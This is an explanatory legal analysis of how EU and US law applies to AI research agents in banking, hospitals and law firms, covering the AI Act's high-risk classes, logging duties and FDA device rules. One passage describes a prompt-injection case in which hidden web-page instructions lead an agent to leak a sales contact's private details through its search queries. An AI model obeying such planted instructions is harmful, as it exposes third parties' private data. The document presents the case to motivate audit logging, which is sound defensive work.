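# Audit trails and human oversight of AI research agents in finance, healthcare and legal work: what the law requires

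## What research agents do and what the law asks of them

An AI research agent is software that takes a question, plans a search, consults many sources over several steps and writes a report with citations. Vendors often sell these systems as "deep research". Banks, hospitals and law firms can use them for work that would otherwise go to a junior analyst, a registrar or an associate. The law already governs that work, including which records a firm must keep, who may open a patient's file and what a lawyer may put before a court. Legislators and regulators wrote few of these rules with research agents in mind, so most of the law in this area consists of older duties that have to be applied to a new kind of tool.

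### Three cases

Three invented cases illustrate the differences between these fields. In the finance case, a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers and for itself) has an agent write a memo on a listed company. An analyst edits the memo, and the firm sends it to clients. In a variant, the same agent gathers facts on a person who has applied for a loan.

In the hospital case, an agent reads a patient's record and the medical literature and suggests a treatment to the physician. In the law-firm case, an agent drafts a memo on a point of law, and a lawyer works it into a court filing. In a variant, a judge deciding the dispute receives the memo.

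The law can treat the same software differently depending on what it is used for. The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes heavier duties on systems used for certain listed purposes, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness and helping a judge research the law.

### One run, step by step

A run is everything an agent does from receiving one question to delivering its report. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into planning, question development, web exploration and report generation. Anyone reconstructing a run later needs a finer division, because evidence is created and lost within each stage. Suppose the broker-dealer's analyst asks for a memo on whether the listed company can repay its debts.

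A research agent may work from a different prompt than the one the user typed. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for software developers, in ChatGPT a smaller model asks the user clarifying questions, a model then rewrites the request as a longer prompt, and the research model works from that prompt. A firm that calls the research model through OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, gets neither of the first two steps unless it builds them. If a model rewrites the request, a firm that keeps only what the analyst typed has no record of the instruction the agent followed.

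The agent then makes a plan. *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's documentation, describes a setting that makes the agent return its plan and wait for a person to amend or approve it. The setting is off by default. When it is on, the plan, the person's changes and the approval all leave a record before the first search. Otherwise, the plan may exist only in the agent's working memory. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan because the model loses part of its text once a run exceeds 200,000 tokens (word fragments). The saved copy is meant to keep the agent on course, and customers may not be able to retrieve it later.

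Searching and reading leave the fullest evidence. Google estimates that its agent runs about 80 search queries for a typical task and up to 160 in its more thorough version, within a limit of 60 minutes. The output from OpenAI's models lists each web search, each page opened and each search for text within a page. It also lists searches of uploaded files, calls to outside data sources and any code the model ran. A page may have changed by the time an examiner asks about it, so a firm that wants to show what the agent read has to save the page's text, not just its web address.

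A search query can also disclose private information. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent that reads the page puts a sales contact's private details into its next search. In the hospital and law-firm cases, the list of queries is therefore the first place to look for a leak of patient or client information.

The agent takes notes as it reads. A prompt in *DAGent* (2026), a paper on planning in research agents, includes an instruction to keep "internally" a running list of key facts, figures and dates with their sources. Customers of commercial services see only part of such intermediate work. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, the reasoning items that a developer can retrieve are internal summaries or plans that the model generates. Google's equivalent summaries are off by default. Because the model writes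 these summaries itself, they are weak evidence of why the run went as it did.

Larger systems also delegate. Anthropic's lead agent gives each subagent an objective, guidance on tools and the limits of its task. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings. Condensing can introduce errors in facts and citations, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to a game of telephone. The researchers traced errors in three open-source systems to the agent that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. To trace errors, they needed each agent's inputs and outputs, not just the final report and a list of visited pages, and they had to extract them differently for every system.

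An agent may write several drafts before a person sees one. The agent in *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025) lists quality criteria, checks its draft against each of them and writes itself critiques for another round. In Anthropic's system, an agent that did not write the report adds the citations after the report is finished, working from the text and the source documents. In OpenAI's example code, each citation gives a title, a web address and a position in the report's text, but the reader still has to find the supporting passage on the web page.

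The analyst then edits the text. If the analyst asks the agent for changes, the system produces a new version and the request is evidence. If the analyst pastes the text into a word processor and edits it there, the agent's log won't include what may be the most important changes. An intervention log would cover both cases by recording each time a person approved, changed, rejected or stopped the agent's work, and what that person had seen. A firm whose staff edit outside the agent has to create that record by other means.

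The vendor may not keep its record of a run for long after delivering the report. When storage is switched on, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests and the data sent to outside sources for 30 days, unless the customer has arranged for zero data retention. VentureBeat reported at the launch of Google's API that it kept a run's history for one day on the free tier and 55 days on the paid tier. Broker-dealers, however, must keep many of their records for years. A firm also can't recover the evidence by asking the question again, since Anthropic found that its agents take different paths even from identical prompts. Anthropic added full tracing to its own system to diagnose failures, but a vendor's debugging trace can serve as a customer's legal record only if the customer can obtain and keep it.

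### Four legal questions

An examiner, a patient or a court may want to know four things about a report that an agent wrote. The law treats them separately in the duties described below.

An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what did something, when, and on what information. An event log, the time-stamped list that a system makes automatically, is only the raw material for one. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call for a record that reveals tampering and keeps approvals and waivers alongside the technical events. In their example, a bank's mortgage assistant has recommended an unsuitable product. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was running, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who had approved them. In many organisations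 that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

Source traceability is the ability to follow a claim in a report back to the passage said to support it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. A milder fault is citing the wrong source for a claim that a different source supports, which *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found for a substantial fraction of claims.

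Human oversight means arrangements that let a competent person understand, check, change or stop what the system does. *Deep Vs. Interactive Research* (Schwarz, 2025) contrasts a run that no person steers after launch with research in which a person guides smaller steps and inspects each one. A product's design limits which of these a customer can choose. For example, customers cannot require approval of each call when OpenAI's deep research models read private data through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside sources. OpenAI reasons that human review adds less here because these calls only read data. A hospital might value review more, because each call exposes part of a patient's record.

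Ojewale and colleagues describe accountability as requiring identifiable actors, a forum that can question them and the possibility of consequences. In the hospital case, those who might have to answer for the result include the provider (the AI Act's term for the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name), the deployer (here, the hospital that uses it) and the physician who accepted the suggestion.

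An organisation can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose the broker-dealer's memo reports a 12% fall in the company's debt and cites the annual report. The firm has kept every query, page, note and draft in storage that nobody can alter. The log shows that the figure first appeared in a subagent's condensed notes and that no page the agent opened contains it. The audit trail is excellent even though the claim has no support. If the analyst approved the memo without being able to open those notes, the firm has a named person to answer for the memo but had little real oversight of it.

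The law firm can have the opposite problem. Its lawyer checks every authority in the memo and attaches the relevant passages, so a reader can trace every claim, but then deletes the record of the agent's run. If the client later asks whether its confidential facts went into the agent's web searches, the firm cannot tell.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that very different runs can end with the same claims resting on the same sources, so the sources do not reveal how the agent worked. It adds that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any claim. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees US broker-dealers, also separates the two issues, listing agents that act without human validation as one risk and multi-step work that is hard to trace as another.

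### How binding each kind of text is

Rules on these questions come from legislatures, regulators, standards bodies, professions and judges, and they differ a good deal in force.

| Kind of text | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | The EU AI Act |
| Agency rule | A regulator, under a power that a statute grants | The firms and people whom the rule covers | Record-keeping rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
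| Guidance | A regulator explaining how it reads the rules | Nobody directly | FINRA's annual oversight report |
| Technical standard | A standards body | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts it | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems |
| Professional-conduct rule | A court or professional body | Members of the profession | A US state's conduct rules for lawyers |
| Court order | A judge | The people to whom the judge addresses it | An order to disclose the use of AI in filings |

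An agency rule has the force of law only within the power the statute grants, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds it. FINRA is a private body that writes its own rules, but the SEC approves most of them and member firms must obey them. In Europe, a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive generally works through the laws each state passes to carry it out.

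Guidance is the easiest to misread because it often looks like a list of duties. Ruppert's article says it "does not create new legal or regulatory requirements" and does not relieve firms of existing ones. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists steps that firms "may want to consider". But DLA Piper also takes the report to mean that FINRA expects some human oversight, or adapted quality testing, before a firm can show that its written supervisory procedures are reasonably designed. Broker-dealers are required to have reasonably designed procedures. One that ignores the report's suggestions does not break a rule by that alone, but it will have to persuade an examiner that its procedures are adequate for some other reason. Guidance also changes quickly. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reported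 in December 2026 that the 2027 edition covers AI agents again.

Technical standards can gain legal weight indirectly. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a European standard that the Commission has formally listed is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider may comply another way, but it must then prove that it meets those requirements. A hospital can also write a standard into its purchase contract, which makes the vendor contractually bound to the hospital to follow it.

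Professional-conduct rules apply to the person, not the software. The American Bar Association's Model Rules for lawyers bind nobody until a state adopts a version of them, usually through its highest court. A lawyer who then breaches the state's rules can lose the licence to practise, whoever built the agent. Court orders apply more narrowly. If one judge requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI, the requirement covers filings before that judge, and other judges may not require the same. A trial judge's ruling on AI-written citations may persuade other courts, while an appeal court's reading of a statute binds the courts below it. A court order can also go beyond the general rules by requiring a party to preserve agent logs that no statute obliged it to keep.

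## When a research agent becomes a regulated system

The EU AI Act regulates research agents mainly according to what their providers sell them for. A provider that sells an agent for market research does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, which include automatic logging under Article 12 and human oversight under Article 14, apply if it sells the same software to banks for judging loan applicants.

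Whether a research agent is a regulated system depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product-safety laws, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The relevant products here are medical devices. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The annex has eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, essential services and the administration of justice. Healthcare, investment research and legal practice are not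 areas of their own, so an agent in those fields is high-risk under Article 6(2) only if it matches a narrower entry. The list is closed, and the Commission can change it only under conditions that the Act sets.

The most detailed reading of these categories is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to follow them. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the results below that rest on the draft could still change.

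The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By that October, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems.

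Article 111(2) gives further relief to systems already on the market by applying the duties only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. A European Commission draft gives that date as 2 August 2026, but the draft predates the final amending regulation, so providers should check the amended Act. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which matters for courts and perhaps for public hospitals. If a vendor replaces a research agent's underlying model every few months, the agent may soon lose this relief, depending on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

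### Consumer credit, company credit and securities

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establishing their credit score, so it does not cover the broker-dealer's memo on a listed company. The European Commission gives almost the same example of a system that falls outside the point, one that assesses companies from their balance sheets and financial statements.

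Whether a system is high-risk depends on the financial service as well as the subject. The Commission limits point 5(b) to essential private services, which people need to take part in society or improve their standard of living. These include loans, mortgages, bank accounts and credit-card limits, but not buying securities, margin trading (borrowing against securities to buy more), premium credit cards or holiday loans. An agent that judges whether a broker-dealer's private client may borrow on margin would therefore not be high-risk if its provider intends it solely for that use. If the provider also intends it for ordinary consumer loans, the whole system is high-risk.

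Systems that score small businesses are harder to classify. The European Commission treats sole traders as natural persons, but it excludes from point 5(b) a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. It also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. However, the same example exempts company scoring only if the provider does not intend the system to evaluate anyone's personal finances. An agent that looks into the owner's unpaid taxes and earlier insolvencies would seem to evaluate personal finances, so a lender has reason to treat its classification as doubtful.

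An agent that gathers facts on a loan applicant fits point 5(b) much more closely. The European Commission says that a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and that the firm producing it need not be the firm that grants the loan. A report that ends with the words "low risk" would therefore qualify, even if the agent calculated nothing. A paragraph concluding that the applicant's history gives no cause for concern would probably qualify too, because point 5(b) covers evaluating creditworthiness even without a score. It exempts systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, such as forged bank statements, but this exception does not cover an agent that investigates whether someone can repay a loan.

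A lender that uses such a system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before deploying it. That duty applies from 2 December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

### The exemptions, and why they rarely fit research agents

A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

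- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching, before the assessment begins.

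The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate. It probably is for research agents, because they mostly select and weigh sources. In the European Commission's view, labelling material "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement that goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A preparatory system may give officials general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but may not recommend an outcome or evaluate the case at hand. On this reading, an agent that files an applicant's payslips by month could be exempt, but one that reads them and reports that the income looks unstable could not.

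Tools that check finished work have more room. The Commission's examples include systems that make a decision easier to trace by mapping a person's conclusions to the evidence. A bank could run such an agent after its loan officer has decided, but the agent would no longer qualify if it proposed a materially different decision.

Adding a human reviewer does not change an agent's risk class. In paragraphs 70 and 71, the European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose a provider intends for a system, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A bank that promises to have an officer approve every report is therefore offering only what the law would require anyway. The officer's role matters only as evidence of what the agent does. If the officer carries out the whole assessment and the agent only fetches documents beforehand, the agent's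 task may be preparatory.

Dividing the task among several agents does not avoid regulation either. Under paragraph 75, regulators should judge linked agents as one system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A subagent that only retrieves court records might be exempt on its own, but it loses the exemption once the lead agent turns those records into an assessment of the applicant. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure output that materially influences the case.

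A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. An agent that evaluates an applicant's payment history is profiling the applicant, so its provider cannot rely on any of the four conditions. The European Commission accepts that simply classifying people by age or sex need not be profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement. An agent that only fetches named documents and draws no conclusions from them might still be exempt, but few buyers would call it a research agent.

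### Lawyers, judges and arbitrators

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems that help a court establish and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. It does not cover tools used by the parties' own lawyers because, as the European Commission explains in paragraph 416, parties and their representatives do not act on the court's behalf. A law firm's agent is therefore not high-risk, even if it drafts most of a filing and cites a precedent that does not exist.

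In the variant, the memo reaches the judge, and the agent's classification depends on who commissioned the memo. If the law firm files it, the judge is reading an advocate's document, so the classification does not change. If the court itself uses an agent that the provider intends for judicial research, the system is probably high-risk. The same distinction applies to experts. A court-appointed expert may act on the court's behalf when preparing a report within the court's mandate, but an expert hired by a party does not.

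In paragraphs 421 and 422, the European Commission distinguishes court tools that retrieve legal material from those that interpret it. Keyword searches, document organisation and the retrieval of statutes or case law generally fall outside the high-risk category in point 8(a). A system is likely to be high-risk if it suggests precedents based on the facts of a case, resolves an ambiguity or infers legal reasoning from several sources. Writing a cited memo on a point of law usually involves at least one of these, so a research agent for judges is unlikely to count as a mere search tool.

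The draft does not clearly separate narrow procedural work from interpretation. It treats summaries of published decisions and search results from a public case-law database as narrow procedural work, but it also gives identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text as an example of interpretation. It places a system that reconstructs a timeline of events from the evidence outside point 8(a), although building a timeline requires deciding which events to include and what to do when two documents give different dates. Those choices can affect how a judge understands the case.

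Arbitrators are in much the same position as judges. Point 8(a) also covers alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as an arbitral award generally does. The European Commission excludes procedures, including much mediation, that end in a non-binding recommendation or a voluntary agreement.

### Medical software in the EU

The hospital case takes the product route, which depends on whether the agent is a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, not the AI Act, defines that term. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A tool that only stores records or retrieves literature generally is not a device, but an agent that reads a particular patient's record and suggests a treatment for that patient very probably is.

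Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves, but certification from class IIa upwards must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates.

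That requirement brings in the AI Act. For the product route, the European Commission requires that the system be a product, or a safety component of one, under the listed laws, and that it need third-party assessment. An agent that suggests treatments and falls in class IIa or above meets both conditions. This holds even though the hospital uses the agent through the cloud, because the product route also covers software that a provider supplies as a remote service. The draft names medical devices but does not classify medical software, so the conclusion about the hospital's agent is inferred from the two regulations together.

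The amending regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, the change is meant to exclude systems that only provide user assistance, convenience or more efficient service. This should not affect the hospital's agent, which is itself a product with a medical purpose and does not have to be a safety component. It could affect an assistant built into a scanner to help staff find pages in the manual.

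The later date of 2 August 2028 applies only to the AI Act's duties. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, and the vendor of a new class IIa device needs a certificate before selling it. If a hospital used an agent to decide which emergency patients to treat first (triage), point 5(d) of Annex III would also apply, with its earlier date of 2 December 2027.

This arrangement may not last. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's product annex. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section. If legislators adopt the proposal, most high-risk duties would apply to medical software only through device law.

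### Decision support for clinicians in the US

In the US, the same agent may not be a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals, such as a heart monitor.
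2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

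The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The hospital's agent can meet the criterion on images and signals if it reads only text, including a radiologist's written report. If it also interprets the scan, it is a device, however well it explains its recommendations. A version that advises patients directly would also fall outside the exclusion, which covers only recommendations to professionals.

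Under the 2026 revision, FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a set of options, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy is enforcement discretion and does not change the statute, so FDA could withdraw it.

The most important condition for excluding software from medical device regulation is that a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A physician who can do this can use the software much like a textbook or a colleague's note, and may catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. If the physician cannot check a recommendation, the software is in effect making the decision, so someone else has to establish beforehand that it works, which is the purpose of FDA's medical device review. FDA recommends that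 developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which data and evidence it relies on, and which relevant facts about the patient are missing. Software used for urgent decisions is less likely to be excluded because the physician has too little time to review its recommendations.

Citations help a research agent meet this test, but a physician can't tell from a list of twenty papers why the agent chose one drug over another, or whether it overlooked a kidney test in the patient's record. To review the recommendation, the physician would need the supporting passages, the patient facts that the agent used and any contrary evidence. The model's own summary of its reasoning would be a poor substitute. The statutory test depends on what the software is for, so one bad citation would not make it a device. But a provider whose citations regularly fail to support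 its recommendations would find it harder to argue that the product exists to enable independent review. It is possible but doubtful that the hospital's agent qualifies for the exclusion.

Under European law, a physician's review does not exempt software from device regulation, because Rule 11 covers software that informs decisions made by someone else. An agent that shows its evidence well enough to avoid device regulation in the US could still be a class IIa device in Europe and, from August 2028, a high-risk AI system.

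### What remains of Colorado's AI law

Of the US states, Colorado came closest to the EU's approach. Its 2024 statute, Senate Bill 24-205, placed duties on developers and deployers of AI systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions", including whether, or on what terms, a consumer would receive financial or lending services, health care or legal services. The statute would have covered the loan variant. It fitted the other cases less well, because it was about access to a service, and a lawyer's research memo does not usually decide whether a client gets a lawyer. It also exempted some AI recommendations in health care that take effect only if a provider acts on them.

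The statute never took effect in that form. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, then appear to have replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decision-making, Senate Bill 26-189, which has a start date of 1 January 2027. The replacement appears to keep lending and health care in scope but drop legal services. It relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and opportunities for human review, rather than the original's risk-management programmes and impact assessments. A lender should confirm these points, including the start date, in the enacted text, given how often Colorado has changed course.

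### How the three cases come out

The table gives the most likely results. A firm whose agent falls outside the high-risk class still has its ordinary duties on records, confidentiality and professional conduct.

| Use of the agent | EU AI Act | FDA or Colorado | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on a listed company | Not high-risk | Neither | Little, unless the agent also assesses individuals for credit |
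| Facts on a loan applicant | High-risk from 2 December 2027 | Colorado's replacement law probably applies | Whether an agent that only fetches documents is exempt |
| Treatment suggestion to a physician | High-risk from 2 August 2028 | A device unless it meets all four criteria | Whether the physician can really review the basis |
| Memo for a lawyer's court filing | Not high-risk | Neither | Little under the draft guidelines |
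| Memo for a judge | High-risk from 2 December 2027 if the court or its appointee uses the agent; not if a party files the memo | Neither | Where retrieval ends and interpretation begins |

These results assume that each provider intends its agent for the use in question. A vendor of a general research agent may not have mentioned lending, medicine or courts, or may have excluded those uses.

### Whether a provider can describe its way out

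A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states. In paragraph 12 of its draft, the European Commission tries to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk duties simply by excluding a use in their terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples, presentation or market positioning promote the excluded use. For example, it would not be enough for a vendor to forbid credit assessment in its terms if its sales demonstration features a loan applicant. Any limit on use has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's material.

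If a provider presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for a broad range of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Many research agents fit that description, so on this reading their providers may already be selling high-risk systems.

This is probably the most contestable passage in the draft. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and uses a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside that purpose. A provider could argue that the Commission has counted merely foreseeable uses as part of the intended purpose. The Commission would presumably answer that a provider who advertises an agent for any kind of research has specified every kind. Until the Court of Justice decides between these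 readings, a vendor that stays silent about high-risk uses is taking a legal risk.

A provider that consistently excludes those uses can avoid the duties, but they may then fall on its customer. The European Commission notes that under Article 25(1), anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. A bank that turns a general agent into a tool for assessing borrowers could therefore become responsible for technical documentation and logging features in software it did not build. The bank would need the vendor's cooperation before relying on the agent in this way, and a vendor that has excluded the use has little reason to cooperate.

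The documentation and registration rules also give providers a reason to describe their systems narrowly. A provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption must record its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database, where customers can look it up. Market surveillance authorities can ask for that record, order corrections and, as the European Commission points out, fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. A provider that says its agent was never intended for an Annex III use has no exemption to register. Authorities can still challenge that position, but they have to find the system without a database entry.

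FDA can also look beyond a product's label to determine its intended use, considering advertising, statements by company representatives and the circumstances in which the company sells it. If a vendor calls its agent a literature tool but its sales staff show hospitals how to get treatment plans from patient records, the vendor could not count on the disclaimer in either jurisdiction.

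## What an automatic log must contain and what it can prove

From December 2027, an agent that assesses loan applicants will have to be able to log its own activity. The AI Act states the purpose of these logs and the minimum time firms must keep them, but it does not list what a research agent must record, so providers must work that out themselves. A log that meets the Act's requirements may still lack information that a regulator or court later asks for.

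### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

Article 12(1) requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment left that wording unchanged. The requirement concerns the system's design, so it falls on the provider. Notes that an analyst types up after a run would not meet it, because they are not automatic.

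Under Article 12(2), the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which a change to it amounts to a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing a research agent's underlying model could be one, so the log should show which model was running. Beyond these logging purposes, Article 12 requires only a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose.

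Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, though other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change that minimum. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years. In the third year, a regulator might therefore have access to the system's design documentation but not to any log of how it handled a particular applicant.

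The condition about control leaves a gap when an agent runs on another company's model. Suppose a software company builds a loan-research agent on such a model and sells it to a bank. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but the model company is neither, so Articles 19 and 26(6) do not oblige it to keep any logs. It may keep its own records for only weeks, so the software company has to copy what it needs before they are deleted. Article 25(4) helps somewhat by requiring the software company and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Article 13(3)(f) requires the software company's instructions to describe, where relevant, how the bank can collect, store and interpret the logs.

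The Act is less clear about a customer that switches logging off. Article 26(6) covers logs that the system has generated, so a bank whose system generated none would have nothing to keep. But the bank must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system according to them, which it could hardly do without logs. A careful provider would leave logging on by default and tell customers not to disable it.

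Financial institutions whose internal arrangements are governed by EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the records that law already requires. Article 26(5) treats compliance with financial governance rules as sufficient for the separate duty to monitor the system, but the rule on logs has no such wording, so the institution still has to keep them. The retention period in financial law, often several years, probably applies to the logs, though the Act does not state this explicitly. The rule refers only to EU law, so a US broker-dealer has to look to US securities rules for its retention periods.

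### Only biometric systems have a list of fields

Article 12(3) sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Osborne Clarke's text has no equivalent list for other high-risk systems.

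A provider could adapt the biometric list by logging the start and end of each run, the sources searched, the material that led to a result and the reviewer. But of its inputs, a biometric system has to record only those that produced a match, and the nearest equivalent for a research agent would be the pages it cited. A log confined to those pages would omit the ones the agent read but did not cite, where an investigator would look for evidence it ignored.

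*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. The software treats a system ID, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator ID and risk flags as mandatory log fields. These are sensible choices, but Article 12 of the Act does not require them of systems in general. The fields also need interpretation. The Act defines input data to include data that a system acquires directly, so every web page that an agent opens is arguably input, along with the user's question. A log that referred only to the question would have an "input" field but omit most of what shaped the report.

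### The logging standards are unfinished

Two standards should eventually make Article 12 more concrete: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and can give providers a presumption of conformity.

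Neither standard appears to be final. Voting on a draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ran from November 2025 to February 2026. According to Smith, it had reached the final-draft stage by June. In mid-November, *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still listed the European version as a final draft.

The European standard is further behind. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps to that date, providers of credit tools will have about six months to apply the standard before the high-risk duties start. The standard will give them no legal advantage until the Commission formally lists it.

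In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). BSI, the British standards body, has already published a related standard on quality management, EN 18286, as Lagonsin reported in July (*BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, 2026).

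The drafts still give some idea of what a provider should record. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, covers the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, in which routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger a log entry. The draft places particular emphasis on errors, including what failed, whether the system retried, what it fell back on and whether it notified the user. For a research agent, this would mean recording that an annual report failed to load and that the agent used a news article instead. The draft includes a sample data structure but does not require a fixed format.

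CEN's draft makes the provider decide how much traceability a system needs. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For the hospital's agent, that could be far longer than six months. Most of the draft's example events, such as changes in temperature readings, processor use or prediction accuracy, come from other kinds of system, so the provider of a research agent would have to find its own equivalents.

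The draft also defines traceability narrowly for Article 12. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to check that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing whether any claim in the agent's report was supported.

### A worked log for the finance case

Suppose the agent writing the broker-dealer's memo on a listed company makes 40 searches through three subagents, opens 120 pages and cites 25 of them, and an analyst then edits the memo twice. A more useful log would record these events. Article 12 does not require such a log here because the memo is not a high-risk use, but a provider that sells the same agent for consumer credit would have to record similar events.

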